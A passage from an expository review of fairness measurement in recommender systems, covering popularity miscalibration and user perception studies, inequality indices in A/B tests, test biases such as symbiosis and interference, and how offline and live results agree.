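Analysts often give more weight to answers from under-represented types of user, such as people who rarely open the app. This works if satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same type are equally likely to answer. Analysts can check more directly by picking some non-respondents at random and trying much harder to reach them, perhaps by paying them. In the example, 430 of the 900 older non-respondents (48%) are satisfied. If the platform got answers from 100 of them and about 48% were satisfied, its combined estimate for older users would be close to the correct 50%, with a margin of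 error of about nine points.

### Popularity as a formula and as an impression

Several user studies have compared computed fairness with people's impressions, mostly by looking at popularity. They build on calibration (*Calibrated Recommendations*), which matches a recommendation list to the mix of a user's past interests. Popularity miscalibration is a mismatch between the popularity of the recommended items and that of the user's past choices.

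To measure it, researchers often sort items into three bins. The popular bin holds the few most-played items that together attract 20% of all interactions, the unpopular bin holds the many least-played items that also attract 20%, and the average bin holds the rest. H(c) is the share of the user's history in bin c, and R(c) is the share of the recommendations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then

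JSD = ½ × sum over bins of [ H(c) × log2( 2H(c) / (H(c) + R(c)) ) + R(c) × log2( 2R(c) / (H(c) + R(c)) ) ]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the popularity mix of a listener's history and that of the recommended list is 0 when the two mixes match and 1 when they share no popularity bin. If the history is 20% popular, 60% average and 20% unpopular songs, a list of five popular and five average songs scores 0.15.

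Lesota, Escobedo and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Versus Perceived Popularity Miscalibration in Recommender Systems*, tested whether people notice what this formula measures. They recruited 56 people with listening histories on Last.fm and generated five lists of ten songs for each. Three lists came from standard algorithms. Of the other two, one contained the most popular songs in the person's five favourite genres and the other the least popular. Participants saw only titles and artists, and rated their agreement with three statements about each list from 1 to 5.

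| List | Matches my preferences | Has a lot of popular items | Has a lot of unpopular items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 4.00 | 3.80 | 2.34 |
| ItemKNN | 3.98 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| MultVAE | 3.82 | 4.30 | 1.95 |
| Most popular in favourite genres | 3.77 | 4.14 | 2.21 |
| Least popular in favourite genres | 2.54 | 2.09 | 3.82 |

Participants noticed differences in popularity. They rated MultVAE's lists as about as mainstream as the deliberately mainstream ones, and significantly more mainstream than the other two standard algorithms' lists. But they thought the first four lists matched their preferences about equally well.

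Lesota and colleagues also asked participants whether each song they recognised was too popular for them, too unpopular, or within their usual taste. They then compared all the answers with the JSD formula. They left out the least popular lists, because only 11 people knew enough of those songs, and used only the 35 people who knew at least half the songs in each remaining list. JSD had a correlation of 0.44 with "a lot of popular items" and 0.32 with the number of songs outside a person's usual taste. It did not correlate significantly with "a lot of unpopular items" or with how well the list matched the person's preferences.

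The formula therefore partly reflects how mainstream people find a list, but it does not predict whether they think the list suits them. The study provides less evidence about unpopular songs because it excluded the lists with the most of them.

The formula also can't tell in which direction a list is wrong. For the listener above, a list of five unpopular and five average songs scores 0.15 too, the same as the mainstream list. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, criticise the measure for this and for ignoring differences within each bin. They propose comparing the two distributions at many points instead. At the midpoint, for example, they find the median popularity of the recommended items and work out what share of the user's past choices were less popular than that:

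direction of mismatch = share of past choices at or below the median popularity of the recommendations − 0.5

If 80% of a user's past choices have at most 500 plays but only half the recommended songs do, the result is 0.3, so the list is too popular for that user. A negative result would mean the list is too obscure. On three of the four datasets Schirmer and colleagues tested, the standard recommender tended to favour items less popular than users' past choices. Methods that reduced popularity for everyone made the mismatch worse. These were offline tests, so they do not show whether the new measure is closer to people's impressions.

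### A correction that listeners missed

*Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* (Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the formula and people's impressions can diverge. In the study, 40 Spotify users received three personalised lists of 25 songs in random order. One came from a standard algorithm. Another used Calibrated Popularity, which re-ranked the algorithm's candidates to match the mix of popular and unpopular songs in the user's profile. The third used FA*IR, which reserves places for a protected group of items, in this case the least popular songs. Participants listened to previews, picked five songs from each list that they might add to their playlists, and filled in a questionnaire.

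| List | Songs from the unpopular bin | Average listeners per song | Miscalibration (JSD) | Rated less popular than the standard list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 661 | 0.25 | – |
| Calibrated Popularity | 28% | 604 | 0.01 | No |
| FA*IR | 81% | 179 | 0.22 | Yes |

Calibrated Popularity almost eliminated miscalibration, but listeners noticed no difference. FA*IR hardly changed the miscalibration score because it replaced lists that were too mainstream with lists that were too obscure, yet listeners noticed the change.

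In the questionnaire, participants reported how popular the songs seemed. The calibrated lists gained both very popular and unpopular songs, so their overall popularity was similar to that of the standard lists. On average, they shared about 16 of 25 songs with the standard lists, while the FA*IR lists shared only about six. The user profiles were also unusual because Spotify gave the researchers only each person's top 50 songs, and they filled out the profiles with songs that Spotify recommended based on those 50. A list that matched such a profile may not have matched what the person listened to.

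Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three lists. In the study's statistical model, FA*IR appeared to have two opposing effects. Participants knew fewer of the songs, which lowered their opinion of the list, but the unfamiliar songs gave them a greater sense of discovery, which raised it. The task may have favoured discovery, since participants were looking for songs to add to a playlist. Someone who wants background music for cooking might care more about familiarity. None of the 40 participants counted as a mainstream listener, so the study can't show how fans of popular music would react to losing most of the hits.

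### What people rate as fair

Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) asked participants whether recommendations were fair, which neither music study did. Their experiment, *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, involved 500 people, mostly users of a Brazilian book review site. Participants rated at least seven films, received ten recommendations and chose one to watch in future. The control group got an uncalibrated list. Other groups got lists calibrated for popularity or production budget, and the calibration accounted for about two of the ten films. Some groups also saw a sentence saying that the list might include lesser-known films, lower-budget films or both, with no mention of fairness.

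The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, among the 430 people who completed the questionnaire and passed an attention check.

| List | Added sentence | The recommendations were generally fair | The films are well known and popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | No | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| Uncalibrated | Yes | 6.12 | 5.99 |
| Calibrated for popularity | No | 5.97 | 5.46 |
| Calibrated for popularity | Yes | 5.76 | 5.66 |
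| Calibrated for budget | No | 5.53 | 5.84 |
| Calibrated for budget | Yes | 5.98 | 5.65 |

The abstract concludes that calibration affected perceived fairness only when the system explained it. But in the detailed results, people rated the popularity-calibrated list as significantly fairer than the uncalibrated one even without an explanation, and also as less popular. Adding the explanatory sentence to the calibrated list did not raise its fairness rating. The uncalibrated list with the sentence received the highest fairness rating, so the sentence made people think the system was fairer even though the recommendations had not changed.

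Some of these differences may be due to chance. Alves and colleagues compared the groups on 15 questions and found significant differences on two. Even with no real differences between the groups, a 5% threshold would produce 0.75 significant results on average. The groups were small, at 67 to 78 people each. If answers about quality varied as much as answers about fairness, a comparison of two groups would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a point. The study found no significant drop in perceived quality, but it could have missed a drop smaller than this.

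Participants' choices also suggest that calibration did little harm. About 20% of people in the calibrated groups chose a film that calibration had added, which is close to those films' share of the list. But participants only said what they would like to watch, and nobody checked whether they watched or enjoyed it.

A pilot study with 365 people showed how the design of a rating form can affect the results. Offline tests on MovieLens data had predicted that calibration would replace about two films in ten, but in the pilot it replaced only 0.8. The form mostly showed lesser-known films, so participants' profiles were much less dominated by blockbusters than those of MovieLens users, and there was less to correct. The researchers had to retune the method using the pilot data.

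Knowing about fairness may not change what people choose. In *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation*, Khan, Herder and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people in the Netherlands to rank 20 songs by preference. After some further tasks, participants saw their ranking again with labels linking some songs to, for example, women artists or LGBTQ+ culture. Twenty-four of the 28 left their ranking unchanged. The researchers suggest that people like to stick to their earlier decisions. Leaving the ranking alone also took the least effort, and someone can support fair treatment of an artist without liking the song any better.

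### Whether wording explains the disagreement

Summaries of this research disagree about whether users notice popularity bias. In a study by Ferwerda and colleagues, 170 people rarely noticed it in lists from standard music recommenders. Lesota and colleagues contrast their own later result with this one, saying that people do notice when the question is about miscalibration rather than popularity in general.

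Their own questionnaire gives only limited support for that explanation. The statement that clearly separated the algorithms was that the list contained a lot of popular items, with no mention of the user's taste. Only the song-by-song question mentioned taste, and its correlation with the formula was lower (0.32 against 0.44). Participants in the other two studies also noticed some differences when the question was simply about popularity. None of the three studies tested two wordings on the same lists, which would measure the effect of wording directly.

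The size and type of the change seem to matter more. Listeners noticed FA*IR's lists, which were mostly unpopular songs, but missed a calibration that added songs at both extremes of popularity. Lesota and colleagues showed everyone five lists, including two extremes, which may have made people more alert to popularity. That can't be the whole explanation, because Alves and colleagues showed each person only one list, and participants still rated the popularity-calibrated films as less well known. However, everyone in that study also saw an indication of each film's popularity and budget, which most services do not provide.

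Wording matters more when the question is about fairness itself. In a questionnaire by Alves and colleagues, the groups differed on whether the recommendations were "generally fair", but not on whether some films had a better chance of being recommended than others. An analyst who had used only the second statement would have found no effect. The researchers also asked participants to say in their own words what makes a film recommender fair, before any question linked popularity or budget to fairness. Most of those who could answer said that it should match their personal preferences, and only some mentioned lesser-known films or films from outside the major studios. Participants were then asked whether it is fair to recommend less popular or lower-budget films occasionally, and their average agreement was about 6.5 out of 7. People may sincerely hold both views, but the second result would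 greatly exaggerate how often users think of fairness to film-makers unprompted.

If most survey respondents take "fair" to mean "suited to me", a high fairness score is evidence that they are satisfied, but it is little evidence of how the system treats providers.

### What providers can add

Providers experience a recommender through the audience and income it brings them. Schirmer and colleagues point out that streaming services typically pay creators according to how much people consume their work, so lost exposure can mean lost income. They also warn that creators may censor themselves to produce what the algorithm rewards. Listeners would have no way of noticing this self-censorship.

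Research with providers is less common than research with users. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023) studied how music artists see the influence and fairness of streaming platforms. Ungruh and colleagues cite this work in explaining how popularity bias makes it harder for lesser-known artists to gain exposure and recognition. Talking with artists can change what a platform measures. Suppose a service recommends an artist's songs 10,000 times in a month, either ten times each to 1,000 existing fans or once each to 10,000 people who have never heard of the artist. If the list positions are the same, the artist's exposure share is the same in both cases. An artist trying to build an audience would probably prefer the second, and could suggest counting new listeners reached instead of exposure share.

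Artists can also misjudge whether a recommender treats them fairly, because they can see their own plays but usually not how often the service recommended comparable artists. A fall in plays may come from the recommender, a new competitor or a weaker album. Interviews tend to miss people who have given up making music, who may have been treated worst. Interviews are therefore more useful for choosing a fairness measure than for estimating how many artists a system treats unfairly.

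Lesota and colleagues report that Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 people, who favoured more fairness to providers and less accuracy when they considered cases where personalisation harmed someone.

Users can dispute even the groups used in a provider-side measure. In Khan and colleagues' study, participants disagreed with how the system classified songs as European or retro, and one thought it useless to categorise music by an artist's attributes.

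### Unfairness that nobody notices

One view is that a fairness measure is valid only if it agrees with people's perceptions. Researchers use popularity miscalibration to show that some users get recommendations that suit them less well. If a method cuts the miscalibration score from 0.25 to 0.01 and listeners are no more satisfied, the score may measure something that does not matter to them. Lesota and colleagues object that developers often optimise such measures on the untested assumption that they reflect people's perceptions.

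The opposing view is that people can be treated unfairly without noticing, because they never see anyone else's recommendations. If a job site shows a woman ten suitable openings and shows equally qualified men ten that pay 15% more, she may still be satisfied with her list. People can also get used to poor service and stop expecting better. Alves and colleagues found that one sentence raised the fairness rating of an unchanged list, which is another reason not to rely on perception. A company could use such sentences to look fairer without improving its recommendations.

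Whether users' opinions can test a fairness measure depends on what it is meant to measure. A user's opinion is direct evidence of how well a list suits them, so a persistent lack of agreement with users counts against a measure of suitability. But one person's impression can't confirm or refute a measure that compares pay, exposure or quality across people, because an artist, for example, can lose exposure without anyone noticing.

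A survey can still reveal some gaps that no respondent knows about, because analysts can compare the average ratings of different groups even if each user rates only their own recommendations. The three main studies were not designed for this comparison. Ungruh and colleagues considered their sample too small to compare types of listener, and over 95% of participants in the film study were women. If answers varied about as much as in the film study, detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two groups on a seven-point scale would require about 340 people in each group.

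The comparison is also valid only if both groups use the scale in the same way. To check this, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same imaginary service, such as one where a listener likes four of every ten recommended songs. Suppose younger and older users both give their own service an average of 5 out of 7, but younger users give the imaginary one 4 and older users give it 5. Older users are applying a more lenient standard, and the equal ratings hide the fact that their own recommendations are only about as good as the imaginary ones, while younger users' are better.

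## Measuring fairness in A/B tests

Even if clicks and ratings mean the same thing in every group, a gap between groups does not show what caused it. An A/B test can show whether a new recommender changed the gap, because it assigns users to versions at random. But platforms usually judge these tests by average engagement, which can rise while the gap widens. Suppose 80% of listeners are younger, 20% are older, and everyone plays ten songs a day. A new recommender raises this to 11 songs for younger listeners and lowers it to 8 for older ones. The average rises by 4%, to 10.4, so the test looks like a success despite the new three-song gap between the groups.

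Comparing results separately for each age group would reveal the problem, but only if the platform has users' ages and its analysts think to check. A measure of inequality between individual users doesn't need group labels.

### Inequality between users

Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn added such a measure to its A/B tests. They use the Atkinson index, which economists often use to compare income inequality between countries. If xᵢ is user i's value on some metric, such as sessions per week, and there are n users, then

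Atkinson index = 1 − [ (sum of xᵢ^(1 − ε)) / n ]^(1/(1 − ε)) / (mean of xᵢ)

The index is 0 when everyone has the same value and rises towards 1 as a few users account for more of the total. The parameter ε sets how much weight the index gives to inequality. Calculating the index with ε = 0.5 means averaging the square roots of the values, squaring the result, dividing that by the mean of the values and subtracting the quotient from 1. The table shows this calculation for four invented users.

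| | Sessions per user | Mean | Atkinson index | Mean × (1 − index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Version X | 1, 9, 9, 81 | 25 | 0.36 | 16 |
| Version Y | 1, 9, 9, 121 | 35 | 0.42 | 20.25 |

Judged by averages alone, version X is no different from the current version, and version Y is better than both. The last column shows the number of sessions per user that, if equal for everyone, someone with this ε would consider as good as the actual distribution. By that standard, both new versions are worse than the current one.

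The index for version X rises from 0.15 with ε = 0.2 to 0.54 with ε = 0.8. When ε is 1 or more, a single user with no sessions pushes the index to its maximum, so engagement data require a value below 1. Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest setting ε by asking decision-makers what they would give up for more equality. In their example, a site expects a million sessions a week, 95% of them from half of its users. Engineers can reduce that half's share to 70%, but total sessions will fall. A manager who would accept a total as low as 900,000 has an ε of about 0.22, and one who would accept 750,000 has an ε of about 0.5.

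LinkedIn treats a 0.01 increase in the index as equivalent to losing 1% of sessions. Under the paper's formula, this is accurate only when the index starts near zero. An increase from 0.50 to 0.51 is equivalent to losing 2% of sessions.

Each version's set of users is called an arm of the test. To check whether a difference between the arms could be due to chance, analysts calculate

z = (index in new arm − index in current arm) / √(V_new + V_current)

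V_new and V_current are the variances of the two estimates. (The paper's printed formula omits the square root.) The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. On real LinkedIn metrics, the variance formula typically gave results within 4% of a bootstrap estimate. It needs only sums of powers of each user's metric, which makes it practical for thousands of experiments.

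A test that includes only some users can give the wrong impression of inequality across the whole site. Suppose three users have 1, 36 and 49 sessions, and a test on the two most active users raises the 36 sessions to 49. Those two users are now equal, but the inequality index for all three rises slightly, from 0.240 to 0.242. LinkedIn therefore also estimates the index for the whole site by combining the test results with existing data on everyone else.

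LinkedIn applied the method to all its experiments for over a year. Each month, a team reviewed the experiments with the largest effects on inequality in either direction. Changes with no effect on the average often helped some users and harmed others. In one case, promoting a feature did not reduce average use of the rest of the site but made engagement more unequal, and the company eventually cancelled it. Faster pages and a low-bandwidth app tended to reduce inequality, perhaps because the least engaged members have slower phones and connections. Another feature notified job seekers of suitable openings within minutes. It narrowed the gap between well-connected members and those with weaker networks, who were less likely to hear about jobs from contacts. The experiments' designers had often not intended these effects.

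These lessons are hard to quantify. The paper does not report how many experiments changed inequality, and its published results for the job feature are multiplied by a random number to keep them confidential. Picking the largest effects from thousands of tests also favours results exaggerated by chance.

A lower inequality index is not always an improvement. Sending fewer notifications to the most active members reduced inequality, but so would any change that made the site worse for them. The index also doesn't show who gains and who loses, so it would stay the same if older and younger listeners swapped outcomes. Group averages, however, can hide differences within groups, so a live test needs both kinds of measure, as Rampisela recommends for offline tests.

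### Too few people in small groups

Group comparisons need many observations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two click rates, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between click rates of 5.0% and 4.5% requires about 28,000 observations in each group. Halving the difference, to rates of 5.0% and 4.75%, raises the number to about 116,000.

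The formula assumes independent observations, but responses from the same user tend to be correlated. If each user sees 20 recommendations and this correlation is 0.05, the required number of recommendations rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 55,000 per group.

Detecting whether a new version changed the gap is harder still, because it requires comparing the gap in one arm with the gap in the other. With two groups of equal size, detecting a half-point change takes about 58,000 independent observations from each group in each arm. If one group is much larger than the other, its estimates add little uncertainty, so the smaller group needs only about 29,000 observations per arm. But if the smaller group makes up 2% of users and each user supplies one observation, the test still needs about 2.9 million people across both arms.

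With only 3,000 older listeners in each arm, a test would detect a fall in their click rate from 5.0% to 4.5% about 15% of the time, so "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the new version was harmless. Reporting the margin of error, here about 1.1 percentage points either way, is more informative. A platform can also assign a larger share of a small group than of other users to the new version, though this exposes more of the group to any harm. Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one is 40%.

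### When both versions learn from the same data

A larger sample reduces chance error, but the result can still be wrong. The platform wants to know what would happen if everyone received the new version instead of the current one. In a test, both versions run at once and usually learn from a shared log, so each benefits from data that the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In the simplest case of their model, with half the users in each arm,

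bias = connection × (usefulness of current version's data − usefulness of new version's data)

"Connection" is how strongly users' data influence one another's recommendations. If the new version produces more useful data, perhaps because it recommends more unfamiliar items, the current version also learns from those data, so the test underestimates the benefit of switching.

A test on a large live recommender provides some evidence of this. It assigned whole countries to either the current version or a new one, which recommended more recently published content. Among countries that kept the current version, those whose viewing overlapped more with countries that got the new version also engaged more with recent content. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation is not rigorous proof.

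The bias can even make the worse version win. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved this in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* for simplified algorithms that learn by trial and error. An algorithm that does badly because it keeps choosing whatever has worked best so far can win when data is shared, since it learns from the other algorithm's experiments without doing as much experimenting itself. Sharing data does not change the winner when the worse algorithm's problem is that it experiments too much. Li and colleagues suggest watching overall results as the apparent winner gets more traffic. If those results get worse, the test has probably picked the wrong version.

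These studies measured performance, so the effect on fairness is an inference. Suppose independent artists would get 20% of exposure if everyone had the current recommender and 35% if everyone had the new one. If both versions train on the same log during an A/B test, the current version learns which independent artists people like from the new version's data, and their exposure under it rises to 26%. The new version learns partly from the current version's narrow recommendations, so their exposure under it reaches only 32%. The measured gain is 6 percentage points instead of 15.

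Brennan and colleagues compared three designs that reduce the bias:

- Data diversion trains each version only on data from its own users.
- User-corpus co-diversion also divides the items, so that each arm has its own users and its own catalogue.
- Cluster randomisation assigns groups of similar users, such as countries, to the same version.

In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, ordinary tests overestimated how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations, by nearly a factor of ten in the worst cases. All three designs reduced the average error. Co-diversion worked best in the main setting and clustering worst. Clustering did not add bias from smaller training sets or catalogues, but it made the estimates less precise.

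When the data is split, each model learns from fewer users than it would after launch. This may most affect small groups, which already supply little data. A data-diverted test could therefore show a wider gap between groups than users would experience after launch, though no study here tested this.

In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate logs in a live advertising system. They first trained a reference model while it served all the traffic in the experiment, so its data came from no other model. They then ran it beside models trained in different ways.

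| Training data | Cost per click | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's own | 19.58 | 1.19% |
| Shared log | 9.73 | 3.13% |
| Separate log | 10.74 | 2.58% |
| Shared log, filtered by bid price | 20.02 | 1.97% |

The aim was to match the reference model, so the higher click rates count as errors. Separate logs were only slightly closer to it than a shared log. The filter, which dropped entries where the other model had bid more, came closer. But the comparison covered three days and one advertiser, and the margins of error overlap heavily. In the same paper's simulation, separate logs were much better than a shared one, so a platform can't assume either result applies to its own system.

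### A small test inside the current system

A new version may also do badly because the current one still shapes almost everything around it. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the bias as

bias = effect measured while a share ρ of users has the new version − effect if everyone had it

Both researchers, who work for the gaming platform Roblox, argue that the bias usually favours the current version when ρ is small. An item that the new version promotes may reach too few people to become popular, and creators have little reason to adapt their work to a system that most users don't have. The training data also come mainly from the current version, so this problem overlaps with symbiosis bias.

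Zheng and Zhao give two examples. A redesigned thumbnail had no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch, but key metrics improved afterwards, perhaps partly because creators updated their images. Changes to the ranking algorithm also had larger benefits after launch than in tests. The paper gives no figures for either case, and comparisons after a launch are not randomised, so other changes could explain some of the improvement.

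The same mechanism could hide both benefits and harms to fairness, although neither example measured fairness. A recommender designed to help new artists might look ineffective when it serves only 5% of traffic, because none of them gains enough listeners to build an audience. The test could also make a recommender that concentrates exposure on a few stars look harmless, because the other 95% of the log comes from a more balanced system. After a full launch, the feedback loop could make either effect much larger.

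The most thorough remedy gives both versions equal traffic and separate training data, but this is resource-intensive. A less demanding option is to increase the new version's traffic in stages, including a period at 50%, and see whether the measured effect changes. Zheng and Zhao also recommend checking how the distribution of views across items shifts as traffic increases. For provider-side fairness, the platform could track each group's share of exposure in the same way. If a group's share keeps changing as traffic increases, the estimate from the small test does not apply to a full launch.

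### Providers who compete across arms

A test that randomises listeners can compare how much exposure each version gives to independent artists, but it can't show how the artists respond, because each artist has listeners in both arms. To measure effects on income or on whether artists keep releasing music, a platform has to randomise the artists. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), a study of the Chinese video app Douyin, notes that a platform can test certain features only by assigning them to creators. The bias from interference between creators may then be as large as the effect itself.

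The bias arises because artists compete for the same places in the ranking. Suppose every independent artist gets 50 plays a day, and a test boosts half of them. The boosted artists rise to 60 plays and the others fall to 40, so the measured benefit is 20 plays. If the boost only moves plays from one independent artist to another, giving it to all of them would put everyone back at 50, with no gain in fairness.

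Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, measured this kind of error on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. For eight days in 2024, they divided viewers and creators into three separate markets with about a million promoted videos in total. One market used only the new promotion algorithm and another used only the current one, so comparing them gave a benchmark free of competition between the two algorithms. In the third market, they ran an ordinary A/B test that assigned half the creators to each algorithm.

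In the ordinary test, videos assigned to the new algorithm got 56% of the exposure instead of 50%. They also reached different people, with average viewer characteristics that differed by 7% to 9% from those of the other videos' viewers. On three measures of engagement, the results were:

| Measure | Benchmark | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | No significant effect | Positive |
| Outcome 2 | Negative | Positive |
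| Outcome 3 | Positive | Positive |

Separate markets are impractical for routine use because they reduce the sample for every other experiment and leave viewers with fewer videos to choose from. Zhan and colleagues instead built a model of which video the algorithm would pick from each set of candidates and how the viewer would respond. They used the model, with a correction for its errors, to estimate what would happen if all creators had the new algorithm. The estimates were close to the benchmark on all three outcomes. The method can also estimate effects on particular groups of creators, which would make it useful for fairness, but the published experiment did not include such estimates. The method covers only short-term effects and works best late in the ranking process, when few candidates remain.

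Another approach changes the list itself. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, rank all the items twice, once with each version. They then try to place each item where it would appear if every provider had its assigned version. If an artist assigned to the current version and one assigned to the new version should both come first, the system picks one at random and puts the other just below. The error of the design is

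inaccuracy = average of (position in the test − intended position)²

In the example of the boosted artists, this would prevent most of the false gain. When everyone receives the same boost, the independents' order does not change, so each artist's intended position is the same in both rankings. The method requires scoring many items twice. Platforms can reduce this computation by including fewer items from the current version in the mixing, but that makes the method less accurate. LinkedIn has used it for connection recommendations to tens of millions of members. The design addresses competition for places, but symbiosis bias remains if both versions still learn from one log.

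### Offline estimators inside a live test

Designs that reduce bias often leave less data, so it helps to get more information from each observation. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) found that the usual comparison of averages wastes much of that information. In one simulation with two fairly similar algorithms, this comparison picked the worse one in 27.5% of 10,000 trials. Inverse propensity weighting, using data from only one of the algorithms, was wrong in 9.1%.

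The weighted estimates for the single algorithms were actually less precise. But both came from the same data, so they tended to be too high or too low together, and much of the error cancelled out in the comparison:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

In an ordinary A/B test, the arms contain different people, so the covariance is zero. To make errors cancel in a live test, Konishi and colleagues introduce an imaginary "middle" algorithm. They compare A with the middle algorithm using A's data, compare the middle algorithm with B using B's data, and add the two differences. With the best choice of middle algorithm, this simplifies to

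estimated difference = average of w × r in arm A + average of w × r in arm B

w = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here r is the outcome, such as the share of a video that the user watched, and a and b are the probabilities that A and B would show that video to that user. If both algorithms are equally likely to show a video, its weight is zero, because the user's response to it doesn't help to compare them. If A shows it 30% of the time and B 10%, its weight is 0.5 in both arms. On average, the video then contributes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 times the outcome, where 0.2 is the difference between the two probabilities.

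Konishi and colleagues tested the method on data from the video app Kuaishou, which include 1,411 users' responses to all 3,327 videos, so the better algorithm was known. The usual comparison needed 350 to 400 observations to reduce wrong choices to 5%, while the new method needed 100 to 200. Unlike ordinary inverse propensity weighting, the method also worked well when the algorithms were very different, because its weights stay between −1 and 1.

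The study did not measure fairness, but a platform could apply the formula separately to each user group and compare the results. If sample sizes fell by a similar proportion, detecting a fall from 5.0% to 4.5% would take between 7,000 and 14,000 observations instead of 28,000, and many more small groups would be large enough to test. This is a guess, since the reductions came from simulated tests with different outcomes. The formula also does not apply directly to the Atkinson index, which depends on each user's total rather than on an average over recommendations.

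Like inverse propensity weighting, the method needs accurate probabilities, but from both versions, and these change whenever a model retrains. It also assumes that a user's response to a video does not depend on which version other people have. It makes a comparison less noisy but does not correct for symbiosis bias, adaptation bias or competition between providers.

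## How often offline and live results agree

These biases make an A/B test an imperfect standard, but it is still the best one most platforms have. Using offline scores to choose which recommenders to test live only works if offline and live results usually agree.

Agreement can mean three things. Suppose a music service tests two new recommenders, A and B, first offline and then live, and records the share of exposure each gives to independent artists.

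| Recommender | Offline test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 20% |
| A | 30% | 24% |
| B | 35% | 22% |

In both the offline and live tests, A and B gave independent artists more exposure than the current recommender did. The ranking differed, with B first offline and A first live. The live gains were also smaller than the offline test predicted, at 4 percentage points instead of 10 for A and 2 instead of 15 for B.

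Researchers usually measure agreement in direction as the share of comparisons in which both tests favour the same system. For ranking, Kendall's τ applies this count to every possible pair of systems:

τ = 2 × (share of pairs that both tests put in the same order) − 1

In the example, the tests rank two of the three pairs in the same order, so τ is 0.33. To compare the size of the changes, researchers can divide the live change by the predicted change, or fit a line to several predicted and live changes and report its slope.

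If a platform only wants to weed out harmful recommenders, its offline results need to match live results in direction. To choose the fairest of several candidates, both need to rank the candidates in the same order. To check a limit such as the 11.1% in the TikTok study, they need to match in size.

### Clicks and sales

Most of the evidence concerns accuracy, and the best record of agreement on which model is better comes from product search at Amazon. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models live using interleaving, in which a platform merges two models' rankings into one list and credits each model for the products that users buy. They also calculated 36 offline measures from about two million logged queries and checked whether each measure favoured the same model as the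 live test. The table shows four of these measures, all calculated on the top ten positions.

| Offline measure | Relevance label | Agreement, all 114 pairs | Agreement, 101 pairs with a significant live difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG | Whether the user bought the product | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Average relevance | Whether the user bought the product | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| nDCG | Estimated purchase probability | 72.8% | 77.2% |
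| Average relevance | Estimated purchase probability | 71.1% | 74.3% |

The worst measure, which averaged purchase probabilities over the top 20 positions, reached only 62.3%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. One possible reason is that a purchase probability averages over everyone who made the same query, while an actual purchase reflects what one user wanted.

Measures based on purchase probabilities also found statistically significant differences between models slightly more often than those based on purchase labels. nDCG separated 99.3% of all possible model pairs with purchase probabilities and 99.0% with purchase labels. A significant offline difference therefore doesn't guarantee that the live difference will have the same direction.

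Conditions at Amazon favoured agreement between offline and live results. The best labels recorded the same event that the live test counted, and the researchers replayed queries soon after users made them. Search is also an easier case than recommendation because the model has the user's query.

Picking the best of several similar systems is harder. *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023) compared offline recall with live click rate for five versions of one algorithm on each of five live services, including a pet shop, a fashion shop and a video streaming site. Recall is the share of held-out items that appear in the recommendation lists. The version with the highest recall also had the highest click rate in only 12.9% of cases, whereas a random choice would be right 20% of the time.

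The figure rose to 34.3% when the researchers predicted each interaction only from earlier ones and gave less credit for finding popular items. Under their best weighting, an item 100 times as popular as another counted about a quarter as much.

These percentages rest on less evidence than they appear to. They correspond to 9 and 24 successes out of 70 cases. The cases combine five services with 14 list lengths, and results for different list lengths on the same service are closely related. The researchers also chose the weighting because it worked best on these same services. Still, Kasalický and colleagues describe an earlier study with a similar result. On the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch, the algorithms that did best offline were less effective live, perhaps because they favoured popular articles. If ordinary offline tests reward popularity too much, they will tend to reject recommenders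 that spread exposure more widely.

Agreement can also depend on how much users have already browsed. Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, scored 800 variants of a recommender for a Czech travel agency offline. They ran 12 of them live for a month with 4,287 users, choosing variants that were close to the best or worst on each offline measure. Among people who had viewed only one or two tours, variants with better offline accuracy tended to get more clicks. The relationship was weaker among people who had viewed more tours and reversed among those who had viewed at least 16. For this last group, variants that recommended more unfamiliar tours tended to do better, perhaps because these users had already seen the obvious choices.

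In user-side fairness evaluation, an nDCG gap between new and experienced users is meaningful only if a higher nDCG means better service for both groups, and the clicks in this study suggest that it may not.

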